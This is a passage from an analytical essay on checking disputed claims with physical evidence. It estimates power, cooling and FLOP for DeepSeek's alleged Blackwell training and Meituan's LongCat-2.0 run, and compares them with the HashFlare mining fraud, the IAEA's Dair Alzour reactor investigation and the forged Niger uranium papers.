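UnemploymentLabs also estimated that V4-Pro needed about 3,000 Blackwells, though the researchers are not confident in such counts. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports a running time of two to three months. Based on the power figures for a GB200, 3,000 accelerators need 6.3 MW of IT power, or 8.8 MW for the whole site at a peak PUE of 1.4. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify data centres from 10 MW, so this site would be just below the threshold.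 Yet at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the cluster could perform 3 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, well above the two stricter limits.

The cluster would be even harder to notice inside a larger site. It would add 4% to Horinger's 170 MW, while cooling estimates made in good faith can be wrong by 40% or more. According to TechNode, DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale site in the region, where it wants to run at least 160,000 Huawei chips for inference. Counting cooling towers therefore could not support or refute the official's claim, even if the official had given an address.

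Cooling also cannot directly distinguish a Blackwell from an Ascend, because both turn a megawatt of electricity into a megawatt of heat. They do differ in how densely they are packed. Nvidia puts 72 accelerators and 132 kW into one rack, while Huawei spreads its 384-chip system over 16 racks, at about 33 kW per rack. Anyone inside the hall could see this difference, but it is not visible from above because the rooftop equipment serves the whole hall. A Huawei design manual also includes designs for halls with 50, 70 and 132 kW per rack and cooling towers outside, so a hall built for Nvidia's density would not be suspicious in China.

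Electricity use is a more promising test. The same amount of computation takes about 2.5 times as much electricity on 910Cs as on Blackwells. If 3,000 Blackwells ran at full power for two to three months, the site would use 13 to 19 GWh. Ascends would need 31 to 47 GWh for the same work, however long they took. An investigator who knew the run's total FLOP, for example from DeepSeek's published parameters and training tokens, could compare it with the site's meter readings. Differences in utilisation could make the chips harder to tell apart. If the Blackwells had achieved 30% and the Ascends 50%, the Ascends would have used only 1.5 times as much electricity. A meter could still distinguish them, but only if it measured this run alone, and DeepSeek would have had to hand over the readings.

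If the dispute ever led to an inspection, purchase or delivery records for network parts could be better evidence of which chips were used than any thermal image of the roof. Patel and colleagues count 14 optical transceivers per chip in Huawei's 384-chip system, which uses no copper for its links. To match 3,000 Blackwells, DeepSeek would have needed about 9,900 Ascend 910Cs and nearly 140,000 transceivers. A Blackwell cluster needs far fewer, because copper cables connect the accelerators within each rack.

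### Data centres emptied after inspection

If the story of the stripped data centres is true, electricity use must have fallen in the halls that lost several thousand accelerators and risen by a similar amount where they were reassembled in China. For 3,000 Blackwells, the change would be up to 8.8 MW, or about 6 GWh a month. It would hardly show in a region's total, but it would be obvious on the emptied building's meter. The operator could hide the drop by filling the hall with other servers or simply wasting electricity, but would have to pay to do so.

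Satellite estimates of capacity would fail here, because chillers stay on the roof after the chips have gone. Moving fans, vapour and thermal images are better suited to the question, since they depend on heat rather than equipment. But nobody could use them, because the reports did not say which countries the data centres were in.

The alleged shipments should also have left customs and sales records. A load of 3,000 chips would fill 375 eight-chip servers and be worth about $210 million at the $70,000 per chip that UnemploymentLabs assumes. Trade statistics are too coarse to reveal it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* mentions an Epoch AI analysis that found trade figures consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of advanced chips through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. DeepSeek's alleged share would be a small part of such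 a flow, and lawful trade could easily hide it. Serial numbers would be more useful if the inspectors recorded them, because a second visit to the same halls could then establish whether those chips were still there. The Decoder cites a Reuters report that Nvidia is developing a way to track the location of Blackwells and later chips, which may eventually make the second visit unnecessary.

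## LongCat-2.0 and HashFlare: claimed computing work tested by arithmetic

The official who accused DeepSeek gave almost no numbers to check, but two companies that claimed to have done large amounts of computing work gave many more. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, says it trained the language model LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 specialised AI chips, which are Chinese by most accounts. HashFlare, an Estonian business, sold shares in bitcoin-mining machines, most of which it didn't have. Meituan's figures are consistent with one another. The earnings HashFlare showed its customers may well have been consistent too, although the mining behind them was largely fictitious.

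### What Meituan disclosed

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. It reports that training took "millions of accelerator-days" with no rollbacks. The company's launch post, as quoted in Nugraha's *LongCat 2.0* (2026), gives the number of chips as "over 50K AI ASICs" (chips designed for one kind of task). There is no technical paper.

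The launch post is vaguer about the hardware than the press coverage. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reported more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, but Nugraha points out that the post never uses the words "domestic" or "Chinese" and names no chip maker. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a third-party summary that Tabbit marks as unverified, calls the chips domestic and says the run took more than a month.

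Meituan disclosed more about an earlier model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) states that training on more than 20 trillion tokens took less than 30 days and that the system was available for 98.48% of that time. For LongCat-2.0, the company has given no site, exact duration or failure rate. Tabbit attributes a cut of more than 70% in failures to Meituan, while Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, attribute a 70% cut to Huawei. An investigator can't use the percentage without the starting failure rate. At the failure rates Meta has reported for its own clusters, a run the size of LongCat-2.0's would have stopped between 500 and 1,400 times.

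### From parameters to days

At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training a model with 48 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens takes 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham start from the same figure and estimate about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. They assume 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for a training run on roughly 6,000 of its Ascend processors. They also assume only 40–75% of the elapsed time produced progress, with the rest lost to failures, restarts and communication delays.

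If 60% of the 1.7 million accelerator-days were productive, they imply a rated chip speed of about 380 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Huawei's 910C has 0.76 times the speed of an H100, or about 750 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It is essentially two processors of the older 910B class in one package, so a 910B would reach about 375 × 10^12, close to the implied speed. The table uses 375 × 10^12 and 30% utilisation.

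| Share of time spent on progress | Accelerator-days | Days on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 million | 21 |
| 75% | 1.4 million | 28 |
| 60% | 1.7 million | 34 |
| 40% | 2.6 million | 52 |

If Tabbit's summary is right, the run lasted "more than a month", which rules out the first two rows. Taken strictly, "millions of accelerator-days" means at least two million, which would take 50,000 chips 40 days. That falls between the last two rows.

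This arithmetic can't show whether Meituan's chips were slow or often idle, because it uses only the product of utilisation and productive time. The third row multiplies 30% by 60% to get 18%. The LongCat-Flash report suggests another combination. That model had at most 31.3 billion active parameters, so training it on 20 trillion tokens required no more than 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Meituan says it used tens of thousands of accelerators. If it used 20,000 with the speed of a 910B, utilisation was only about 20%. With that utilisation and 98% availability, LongCat-2.0 would have run for 32 days, almost the same as before. An investigator who found a log with 20% utilisation and hardly any downtime would have no reason to reject it, although both figures differ from those Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed.

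Some published figures fail the test. An English summary of Machine Heart's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports a 30-day run on a cluster of "5 – 6 million cards". That would be at least 150 million accelerator-days, about 90 times what the model needed. This is probably a translation error, since Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, and 5 to 6 of those units would be 50,000 to 60,000 cards.

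Meituan's launch post has a similar problem. A passage quoted on Hacker News, a technology forum, refers to "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods". Nugraha notes that the same post defines a superpod as up to 48 machines. Ten thousand full superpods with eight chips per machine would contain 3.8 million chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Cambricon, a Chinese chip maker, shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025. Meituan probably meant tens of thousands of chips, arranged in superpods.

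Using the total parameter count, the same mistake as with Reflection AI's Beam, would overstate the run's computation by a factor of 33. Counting only active parameters puts LongCat-2.0 almost exactly at 10^25 FLOP, one of the proposed limits. The number of active parameters varies from 33 to 56 billion with the input, and if the average were 47 billion instead of 48, training on the same 35 trillion tokens would fall just below the limit. Two honest analysts could therefore accept every fact Meituan has published and still disagree about whether it had exceeded the limit.

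### What the memory reveals about the chip

Meituan also says in its post that its accelerators have "significantly less per-device memory" than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham use this to narrow down which chip Meituan used. The description rules out Huawei's 910C, with 128 GB, and the newer 950 series, with 112 to 144 GB. The 910B, with 64 GB, fits, as would a comparable chip from another Chinese maker.

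A second figure supports this. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meituan uses for reinforcement learning. An appendix mentions that the company's production cluster has accelerators with about 60 GB of available memory each, which don't run CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A 64 GB chip would have about that much left after its system software used some. The paper is about scheduling and appeared in April, two months before the launch post, so a company inventing its hardware would have had to plant this detail early, where few readers would look. But the paper and the post both come from Meituan, and the cluster described may not be the one that trained LongCat-2.0.

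The case against the 910C is weaker than it seems, because each of the chip's two processors has its own 64 GB and software can treat them as separate devices. Meituan may have counted each processor separately. Its superpods of up to 48 machines would then make sense, since 48 machines with eight 910Cs each contain 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's large rack system. Tabbit mentions that Meituan's acknowledgements include Huawei's communication library, which makes Huawei the most likely supplier whether the chips were 910Bs or 910Cs. Nugraha lists a published set-up for running the finished model on Huawei's Atlas A2 machines, which belong to the 910B generation. That slightly favours the 910B, although a company can train on one type of machine and serve users from another.

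Whether Meituan counted 910Bs or halves of 910Cs makes no difference to the FLOP calculation, because the speed per device is about the same. But 50,000 halves of 910Cs would appear in purchase records as 25,000 chips. If investigators found deliveries of only 25,000, they would have to establish what Meituan counts as a chip before calling the claim exaggerated.

### A large load without an address

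If a 910B draws half as much power as a 910C, or about 0.7 kW, 50,000 of them need 35 MW. Adding the usual 14% for other IT equipment makes that 40 MW, and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 brings the whole site to between 48 and 56 MW. The chillers at Colossus 2 in Memphis had an estimated capacity of about 1.7 MW each, so cooling the 40 MW would take about 24 chillers of that type. The hall would be about as large as one of the smaller Huawei buildings at Horinger, which is big enough to identify in satellite images.

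The run would also have used between 39 and 46 GWh, if the chips drew their full power for 1.7 million accelerator-days. According to Nugraha, users compared LongCat-2.0 with Owl Alpha, an anonymous model available on the OpenRouter platform from late April 2026, and concluded that they were the same. Meituan has never confirmed this, but in an example in its documentation, the model's output identifies it as "OWL". If the users are right, the main run ended before late April. Someone with access to Chinese electricity records could search for a load of around 50 MW that lasted at least a month and ended by then. Outsiders can't do this, and they can't count the site's chillers without an address.

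Meituan's figures agree with one another, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reasonably call the account "technically feasible and internally consistent". But anyone who knows the formula can produce consistent figures. A forger can choose a model size, a number of tokens, a speed, a utilisation and a running time, then calculate the number of chips. Outside confirmation requires a figure that someone else recorded, preferably for another purpose, such as a utility's meter readings or a chip maker's delivery notes.

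If Meituan had trained the model on Nvidia chips and wanted to hide it, the company would need to invent only the hardware. About 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic could do the same work in a month, so the parameters, tokens and duration would all be true. Recalculating Meituan's own figures could not expose the substitution. An electricity meter could, as in the DeepSeek case, because the H100s would use about 12 to 14 GWh, roughly a third of the Huawei chips' total.

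The model's weights are the only thing Meituan has published that others can examine. They show that somebody trained a model of this size, but not where, on what hardware or from which starting weights. One commenter on Hacker News suspected that the company had reused DeepSeek's weights, which would have saved most of the computation. Comparing the two sets of weights could test that suspicion, and UnemploymentLabs' method might reveal whether an Nvidia chip generated the first random numbers. Until someone obtains such evidence or finds the site, the run on 50,000 non-Nvidia chips remains plausible but unproved.

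### DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips

A smaller claim about Chinese hardware has a less certain origin. In July 2026, a transcript of a private session circulated online, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips.

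Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculated the 23 MW power figure that often accompanies this claim by dividing the chips among 42 of Huawei's 384-chip systems. The figure is not in the transcript. It amounts to 1.4 kW per chip, and with the usual allowances the whole site would need about 31 to 37 MW. The calculation assumes 910Cs, but Liang mentioned the 950 series in the same session, so the estimate could be for the wrong chip.

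His comparison with Nvidia depends on both the chip and the task. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that, in raw speed, 16,000 910Cs equal 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwells, while 16,000 950-series chips equal about 3,100 to 3,600. For training large models, they expect one Nvidia GB300 to do the work of eight to ten Huawei chips, which would make 16,000 Huawei chips equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. A dossier could therefore cite a respectable calculation for equating the same 16,000 chips with either 1,600 or 5,500 Nvidia accelerators.

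Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a further funding round and that Liang was reportedly frustrated that the discussions had become public. This makes it more likely that the transcript is genuine, but doesn't show that every number was copied correctly. Someone who changed 16,000 to 32,000 and 4,000 to 8,000 would keep the ratio the same and create no contradiction. Even if the numbers are correct, they are weak evidence about training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that such a fleet could answer DeepSeek's users and handle much of the work after the main training stage, but they see no evidence that it trained the V4 model from the start.

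### HashFlare

HashFlare made a much simpler claim. From 2015 to 2019, it sold contracts that entitled customers to the output of a share of its mining machines. These machines earn bitcoin by trial and error. Each attempt is a calculation called a hash, and the first miner to find a valid result adds a block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and receives newly created coins. Over time, a miner's expected income is

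New coins earned = own hash rate / hash rate of all miners × coins paid to all miners

A customer who bought a certain hash rate could therefore expect a predictable number of coins, as long as the machines existed.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Sergei Potapenko and Ivan Turogin*, its summary of the case against HashFlare's two founders, says that hundreds of thousands of victims paid their companies more than $575 million. According to the indictment, HashFlare's equipment mined bitcoin at less than 1% of the computing power the company claimed. crypto.news' *DOJ considers appeal of time served sentence in $577m HashFlare Ponzi* reports that, according to the department, the online dashboards showing customers their mining progress were fabricated.

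The evidence that there was a gap is stronger than the evidence for its size. The figure of under 1% comes from the indictment and refers to bitcoin. The department, as reported by crypto.news, said less precisely that the company lacked the computing power to produce most of the cryptocurrency it claimed to mine. Reed Smith, the law firm that defended Sergei Potapenko, says it had incorrect allegations removed from the indictment as part of the plea agreement.

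The Justice Department's summary gives this ratio but not the hash rate HashFlare claimed, so the missing power can't be calculated directly. The Antminer S9, a common mining machine of those years, performed about 14 × 10^12 hashes per second and drew about 1.4 kW. For every 10^18 hashes per second it sold, a company would have needed about 71,000 of these machines and nearly 100 MW, not counting cooling. With 1% of that capacity, it would have had about 700 machines drawing 1 MW. The best power estimates in the AI cases were reliable to within a factor of about 1.4, and a hundredfold shortfall would have been obvious from a single electricity bill, whatever type of machine HashFlare used.

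The shortage showed when customers tried to withdraw their coins. The Department of Justice's *United States vs. Sergei Potapenko and Ivan Turogin* explains that the defendants could not pay them in the mined currency they had promised. Prosecutors say the two men resisted some requests and met others with coins bought on the open market. The Record's *Estonians behind $577 million cryptomining fraud sentenced to 16 months* traces HashFlare to HashCoins, a company they founded around 2013, which advertised and sold mining equipment but didn't manufacture any.

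Police arrested Potapenko and Ivan Turõgin in Estonia in November 2022, and Estonia later extradited them to the United States. On 12 February 2025, each pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison (cryptonewz, 2025). Prosecutors asked for ten years, but on 12 August Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced them to 16 months. According to CryptoRank, they had already spent that long in custody, so some reports give the sentence as 16 months and others, including Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), the firm that defended Turõgin, as time served. Lasnik also fined each man $25,000 and ordered community service and supervised release. The men forfeited property worth more than $450 million.

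### Why the display lasted

A fabricated dashboard can go undetected for years if its numbers match what real mining would have earned. The hash rate of all miners and the number of new coins are public, so HashFlare could calculate what a customer's contract should have earned and display that. A customer who repeated the calculation would have got the same result. Reed Smith's defence is consistent with this, since it argues that customers received the correct rate of return for mining and that the cryptocurrency paid to them is now worth more than $5 billion. Prosecutors dispute that this makes the customers whole, partly because the data on their earnings was fabricated. Even if the firm is right about the returns, most of the machines that were supposed to earn them didn't exist.

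Payments made the display more convincing. Coins bought on an exchange are worth as much as mined coins, so a customer who received some had little reason to ask where they came from. LongCat-2.0's published weights have the same weakness as evidence, because Meituan could also have produced them another way.

The large number of customers probably also helped hide the shortfall. If there were at least 200,000, they paid less than $3,000 each on average, too little to justify hiring an auditor. Each customer saw only one small contract, which any mining hall would have seemed large enough to fulfill. The shortfall appeared only when someone compared all the contracts combined with the machines. Visitors might not have noticed it either, because HashFlare did own some equipment, and several hundred noisy machines look like a real mining business to anyone who doesn't know there should be tens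 of thousands.

Electricity would have been the easiest thing to check, because it is one of a mining company's largest running costs and every machine adds to the total. But a customer who was content with the dashboard had no reason to request the bill, and a company that invented its mining results could also have forged the bill. A useful check required a meter reading from the utility and a count of all the contracts sold.

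## Dair Alzour: cooling and power as evidence when the accused alleges fabrication

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building in the desert of eastern Syria, near the Euphrates. Seven months later, the United States announced that it had been a nuclear reactor under construction. Syria said the evidence was fabricated and the building was an ordinary military one. HashFlare's customers could have asked to see the machines, but the building in Syria no longer existed. Inspectors had to infer its purpose from the remaining pumps, pipes and cables, and from images of the site.

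### The American dossier

Outsiders suspected a reactor before the American government commented publicly. In October 2007, the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington (ISIS, 2007) measured the building on a satellite image. Its sides were about 47 metres long, and it stood about 780 metres from the river, where analysts saw what looked like a pump station.

On 24 April 2008, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) accused Syria of building a covert reactor that could produce plutonium, with North Korean help. Officials presented satellite imagery, computer models and a CIA video. The video included photographs from inside and around the building at various stages of construction, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. A spy had supposedly taken some of them, Gjelten (2008) reported for American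 public radio. Jeffrey Lewis, who writes about nuclear weapons, greeted news of the photographs with "finally, some evidence" in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), which suggests that a square building with a pump station had not convinced him.

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had already told the BBC that the building was unfinished, empty and "related to the military". *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (al-bab, 2026) describes the interview and adds that Syria quickly cleared the ruins and invited no journalists. That looked suspicious, but American claims about Iraq's weapons had proved false only a few years earlier, so other governments had reason not to take a spy's photographs on trust.

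### Water for 25 megawatts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, was responsible for checking the accusation. The accusation was specific enough to test. It described a reactor similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon, in which graphite slows the neutrons and gas carries heat out of the core. The reactor would produce 25 MW of heat and generate no electricity, so all of that heat would have to leave the site. The site had no visible cooling towers, so the heat would have had to go into the river.

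The necessary flow of water depends on how much the water warms up on its way through:

Flow in litres per second = heat in kW / (4.19 × warming in °C)

Removing 25 MW of heat takes about 600 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10°C, and twice as much if it warms by 5°C.

IAEA inspectors visited on 23 June 2008. The agency's first report to its Board of Governors, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), describes the pumping capacity as adequate for a 25 MW reactor and the electrical supply as sufficient to run the pumps. It gives no flow rate or temperature, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. "Adequate" also sets only a minimum, since pumps three times as large as a reactor needed would be adequate too.

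The IAEA reported that the building and its water supply resembled those of a reactor site, but that a non-nuclear purpose "cannot be excluded". American diplomats treated the same report as stronger evidence. The subject line of their cable, *IAEA/SYRIA* (2008), includes the phrase "multiple smoking guns".

The layout of the pipes was better evidence than the capacity of the pumps. Syria claimed that the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km to the east. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) compared this claim with satellite images from before the raid. At that time the pumps were not connected to the plant. Pipes carried river water to the building, and another pipe ran from the building back to the river, downstream of the pump house. Unlike a treatment plant's supply, a cooling system that takes water from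 a river needs such a return pipe.

After the raid, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe from the pumps to the treatment plant. This may have been a sensible use for pumps that no longer had a building to serve, but it changed the physical evidence. An inspector who arrived in June 2008 without older images would have found a site that fitted Syria's story, because only dated images from before the dispute revealed the change.

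### Electricity, staff and barite

Syria told the inspectors that the building could not have been a nuclear facility because the area had too little reliable electricity, the country had too few qualified people, and the site lacked large quantities of treated water.

The IAEA answered the point about electricity fairly well. Inspectors found buried high-voltage cables and transformers, and all the river pumps were running when they visited. The pumps alone would account for a significant fraction of the electricity such a reactor needs. Raising 600 litres per second by 60 metres, roughly the height of the building above the pump house, takes about 350 kW even without losses. From this the agency concluded that the supply was "possibly sufficient" for the whole reactor, a weaker finding than the one on the pumps. It also listed treated water among the services available at the site. It gave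 no headcount in response to the point about staff, but foreign specialists could have made up for a domestic shortage.

Purchase records were suggestive but ambiguous. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and the buyer stopped the deliveries after the raid. At least one of these explanations was false or incomplete, but the IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear use.

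### The uranium particles

The samples that inspectors took in June 2008 contained particles of natural (unenriched) uranium. Their composition showed that they came from chemical processing and not from the local soil. Syria replied in November that the particles were very few and must have come from the Israeli missiles. It pointed out that one sample contained three particles while four others, taken within 30 metres, contained none.

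The IAEA considered the missile explanation improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution, but it could not establish where the particles had come from. They did not fit the original accusation perfectly either, because according to the information the agency had received in 2008, nobody had yet put nuclear material into the reactor. The particles were therefore evidence of some nuclear activity connected with the site, but did not show whether the building had been the reactor in the American photographs.

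### From "cannot be excluded" to "very likely"

By May 2011 the IAEA had concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. The pumps had been just as adequate in 2008, so something else must have changed the agency's assessment.

Images of the ruins were probably the most important addition. Two member states supplied pictures taken shortly after the raid, in which the IAEA identified a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, shielded spaces for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel. The agency also obtained its own radar image, which agreed with the others as far as its resolution allowed. It described the American photographs of the reactor vessel as "not inconsistent" with its estimate of the containment structure's size. It used these photographs and the other evidence to estimate that the core had 843 fuel channels.

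Syria's alternative explanation, that the building was for missiles, also failed. The openings and construction materials were wrong for storing or launching missiles, and a missile building would not need so much river water. The government supplied no documents to support its account and, after June 2008, did not let inspectors return to the site or see the debris.

Part of the comparison was easier to pass than it sounds, because the IAEA notes that known reactors of this type differ in the size of the core, the position of the fuel pond, the depth below ground and the use of cooling towers. The more variation the inspectors accept, the more buildings will match. The agency acknowledged that absolute proof is impossible in such cases, so it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. Its Board found Syria in breach of its obligations in June 2011 and reported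 it to the UN Security Council.

### Kelley's objections

Robert Kelley, a former director of inspections at the IAEA, thought the agency had misread the water supply. In *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (Kelley, 2015), he argues that the river pump house made a poor cooling system for a reactor. It stood about 60 metres below the building, with no reservoir in between, so a power cut would have stopped the cooling at once. The pump house would also have sent silt and debris into the heat exchangers, and it stood unfenced and unguarded 25 metres from a public road.

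Kelley believes that the main water supply came from the treatment plant in the desert, which was already there in 2004. The plant stood about 50 metres higher than the building, and its reservoirs could have kept water flowing by gravity. A visible line connected the plant to the building. The IAEA interpreted that line as a narrow pipe for treated water, an electrical cable or both, so the dispute is about the width of a buried pipe. When Kelley sent his analysis to the agency in 2010, it replied that it was not convinced.

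Kelley's criticism also weakens Syria's account. The treatment plant had its own pipeline and pumping station on the Euphrates, which makes it less likely that Syria built the newer pumps to supply it. In Kelley's version, the building would still have received plenty of water. He disputed the route cooling water would have taken to a reactor, but allowed that the building might have been a reactor.

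Kelley's doubts about materials were more serious. He expected a bombed reactor to scatter tonnes of graphite, but the inspectors had found only a few particles, and none of the concrete samples contained barite. Syria's clearance of the site partly answers these doubts, because within seven weeks, long before anyone took a sample, Syria had removed much of the equipment and material and buried the rest. Kelley also states that the graphite was not of reactor grade, whereas the IAEA says the particles were too small for it to measure their purity.

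Kelley also complained that the American photographs were of unknown origin. The IAEA could compare them with other images, but neither of its reports establishes who took them or when.

### What the inspectors found in 2025 and 2026

The question stayed open until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and Syria's new government agreed to cooperate. In September 2025, the IAEA reported uranium from human activity in samples from related locations (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*, 2025). On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the agency about a site it had never declared. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told reporters that inspectors who went there in August had to tear down walls to reach what was inside (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

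Zappei (2026) reports in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* that the IAEA found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. The agency also identified the plant where Syria had made the fuel. At Dair Alzour itself, excavators uncovered cooling infrastructure that the IAEA called "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". That description doesn't establish which pipe would have carried most of the water, so Kelley could still be right about the route.

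The fuel allows a check on the earlier work. Dividing 55 tonnes among the 843 channels the IAEA estimated in 2011 gives 65 kg per channel. A column of uranium 3 cm thick and 5 metres tall weighs about that much and would easily fit in the building. The check is rough because it assumes the thickness and treats all the rods as one core load.

News reports differ on how certain the agency now is. A Reuters article of 1 September, carried by Al-Monitor (2026), said the new report confirmed that the site was a reactor. Eight days later, Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* again gave the wording as "very likely". Kelley told AFP that there was still "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria and suggested that the plutonium may have been for North Korea, as Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* reports. Making plutonium for North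 Korea would still have required a reactor. The Board ended its finding against Syria on 9 September, but excavation was to continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear* (2026).

### Evidence the accusers did not control

The accusers supplied the evidence most specific to a reactor, while most of what the inspectors collected in 2008 was also consistent with other kinds of building.

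| Evidence | Who supplied or collected it | What else it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of a reactor vessel | United States | Very little, if genuine |
| Images of the ruins showing a shield and fuel pond | Two member states | Very little, if genuine |
| Size and shape of the building | Commercial satellites | Many large industrial buildings |
| Pumping capacity | Inspectors, June 2008 | Any plant that releases a lot of heat |
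| Return pipe to the river | Satellite images from before the raid | Other plants with river cooling, but not Syria's missile building |
| Electrical supply | Inspectors, June 2008 | Most industrial sites |
| Uranium particles | Inspectors, June 2008 | Other nuclear work, or contamination |
| 55 tonnes of fuel rods | Inspectors, August 2026 | Another reactor that burns natural uranium |

Pumps that can remove about 25 MW of heat don't prove that a site held a reactor, because a hall with 12,000 GB200 accelerators would release as much. But as at Colossus 2 in Memphis, a large shortfall in cooling would have counted heavily against the claim.

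The match between the photographs and the visible site was also weaker evidence of authenticity than it may appear. ISIS had published the building's dimensions and the probable pump station six months before the American briefing. A forger could have used these details to stage or draw a reactor that fitted inside the building. Pump capacity was a better test because the inspectors assessed it after the accusation was public, when the accusers could no longer adjust the alleged power to match.

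The accusers could have affected even some of the evidence that inspectors collected. Israel had dropped tonnes of munitions on the site before anyone took a sample, so Syria's explanation of the particles needed an answer. The fuel rods are much harder to explain as a forgery, because a forger would have had to bring 73 tonnes of uranium into Syria unnoticed and wall it in. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Israel had threatened new air strikes if the site remained unsecured. That threat could explain why the Syrian government disclosed the uranium, but not how it got there.

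## Iraq and Iran: physical objections to disputed weapons evidence

Pumps and pipes supported the accusation at Dair Alzour, but physical facts can also count against an accusation. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American analysts had physical objections to a reported uranium purchase and to a defector's account of mobile germ laboratories. Both objections were sound, but the American government used the claims anyway. In 2012, critics found an error of more than ten-thousandfold in a graph attributed to Iranian weapons scientists, but they could not establish whether it was forged.

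### 500 tons of yellowcake

In October 2001, the CIA circulated a report from a foreign intelligence service, widely said to be Italy's, that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report, on 5 February 2002, included the purported text of the agreement. A week later, the Defense Intelligence Agency put the quantity at 500 tons of yellowcake (lightly processed uranium), according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*.

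Analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau objected before anyone in Washington had examined the papers behind these reports. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) quotes notes of their argument that so large a shipment would be very difficult to hide, and that the French, who appeared to control the mining, milling and transport, had little interest in selling to Iraq. At 20 tons per lorry, 500 tons would fill 25 lorries, all of which would have had to leave mines run by a French-led company.

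Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, a collection of documents from the period, quotes a November 2001 cable from the American embassy in Niger. According to the cable, the head of the French-led mining consortium had told the ambassador there was "no possibility" that Niger's government had diverted any of 3,000 tons of yellowcake. The alleged sale of 500 tons would have taken a sixth of that amount, too much for a mining company to overlook in its accounts. But the consortium head was denying a leak from his own business, and he was talking about existing uranium, while the reports described a future delivery.

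The objection about the lorries made delivery unlikely, but the papers could still have been genuine, because two governments can sign a contract that they will never manage to carry out. Analysts who believed in the deal could therefore accept the objection and keep their opinion. Similarly, a former American ambassador went to Niger to look into the matter, and the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that his findings, circulated in March 2002, changed nobody's assessment. Most analysts thought the findings made the deal more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought they confirmed that Niger was unlikely to sell.

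The IAEA received copies of the papers from the United States in February 2003. On 7 March its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they were not authentic. His staff had compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. One disputed letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the CIA agreed four days later.

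The physical objection therefore came about a year sooner, but the check of names and dates was far more conclusive. That check took the IAEA about a month once it had the papers, and it ended the argument over their authenticity. The long delay was on the American side. State Department analysts suspected a forgery by October 2002, but the Senate committee faulted the CIA for not obtaining and examining the papers until well after they were available.

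The physical objection was less decisive than checking whether a minister held office on a given date, which has a yes-or-no answer. Nobody had measured how often 25 lorries of uranium can leave a mine unnoticed, so analysts could disagree about whether the shipment would be "very difficult to hide". An audit of the mines' stocks could have made the physical objection nearly as decisive, at least for uranium that had supposedly left already.

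Investigators could apply both kinds of test to a forged purchase record for accelerators. If the record named a sales manager who had left the supplier two years before the invoice date, they would not need to compare the number of chips with the site's megawatts. But such a check exposes only that document. ElBaradei's finding did not identify the forger or settle whether Iraq had looked for uranium elsewhere.

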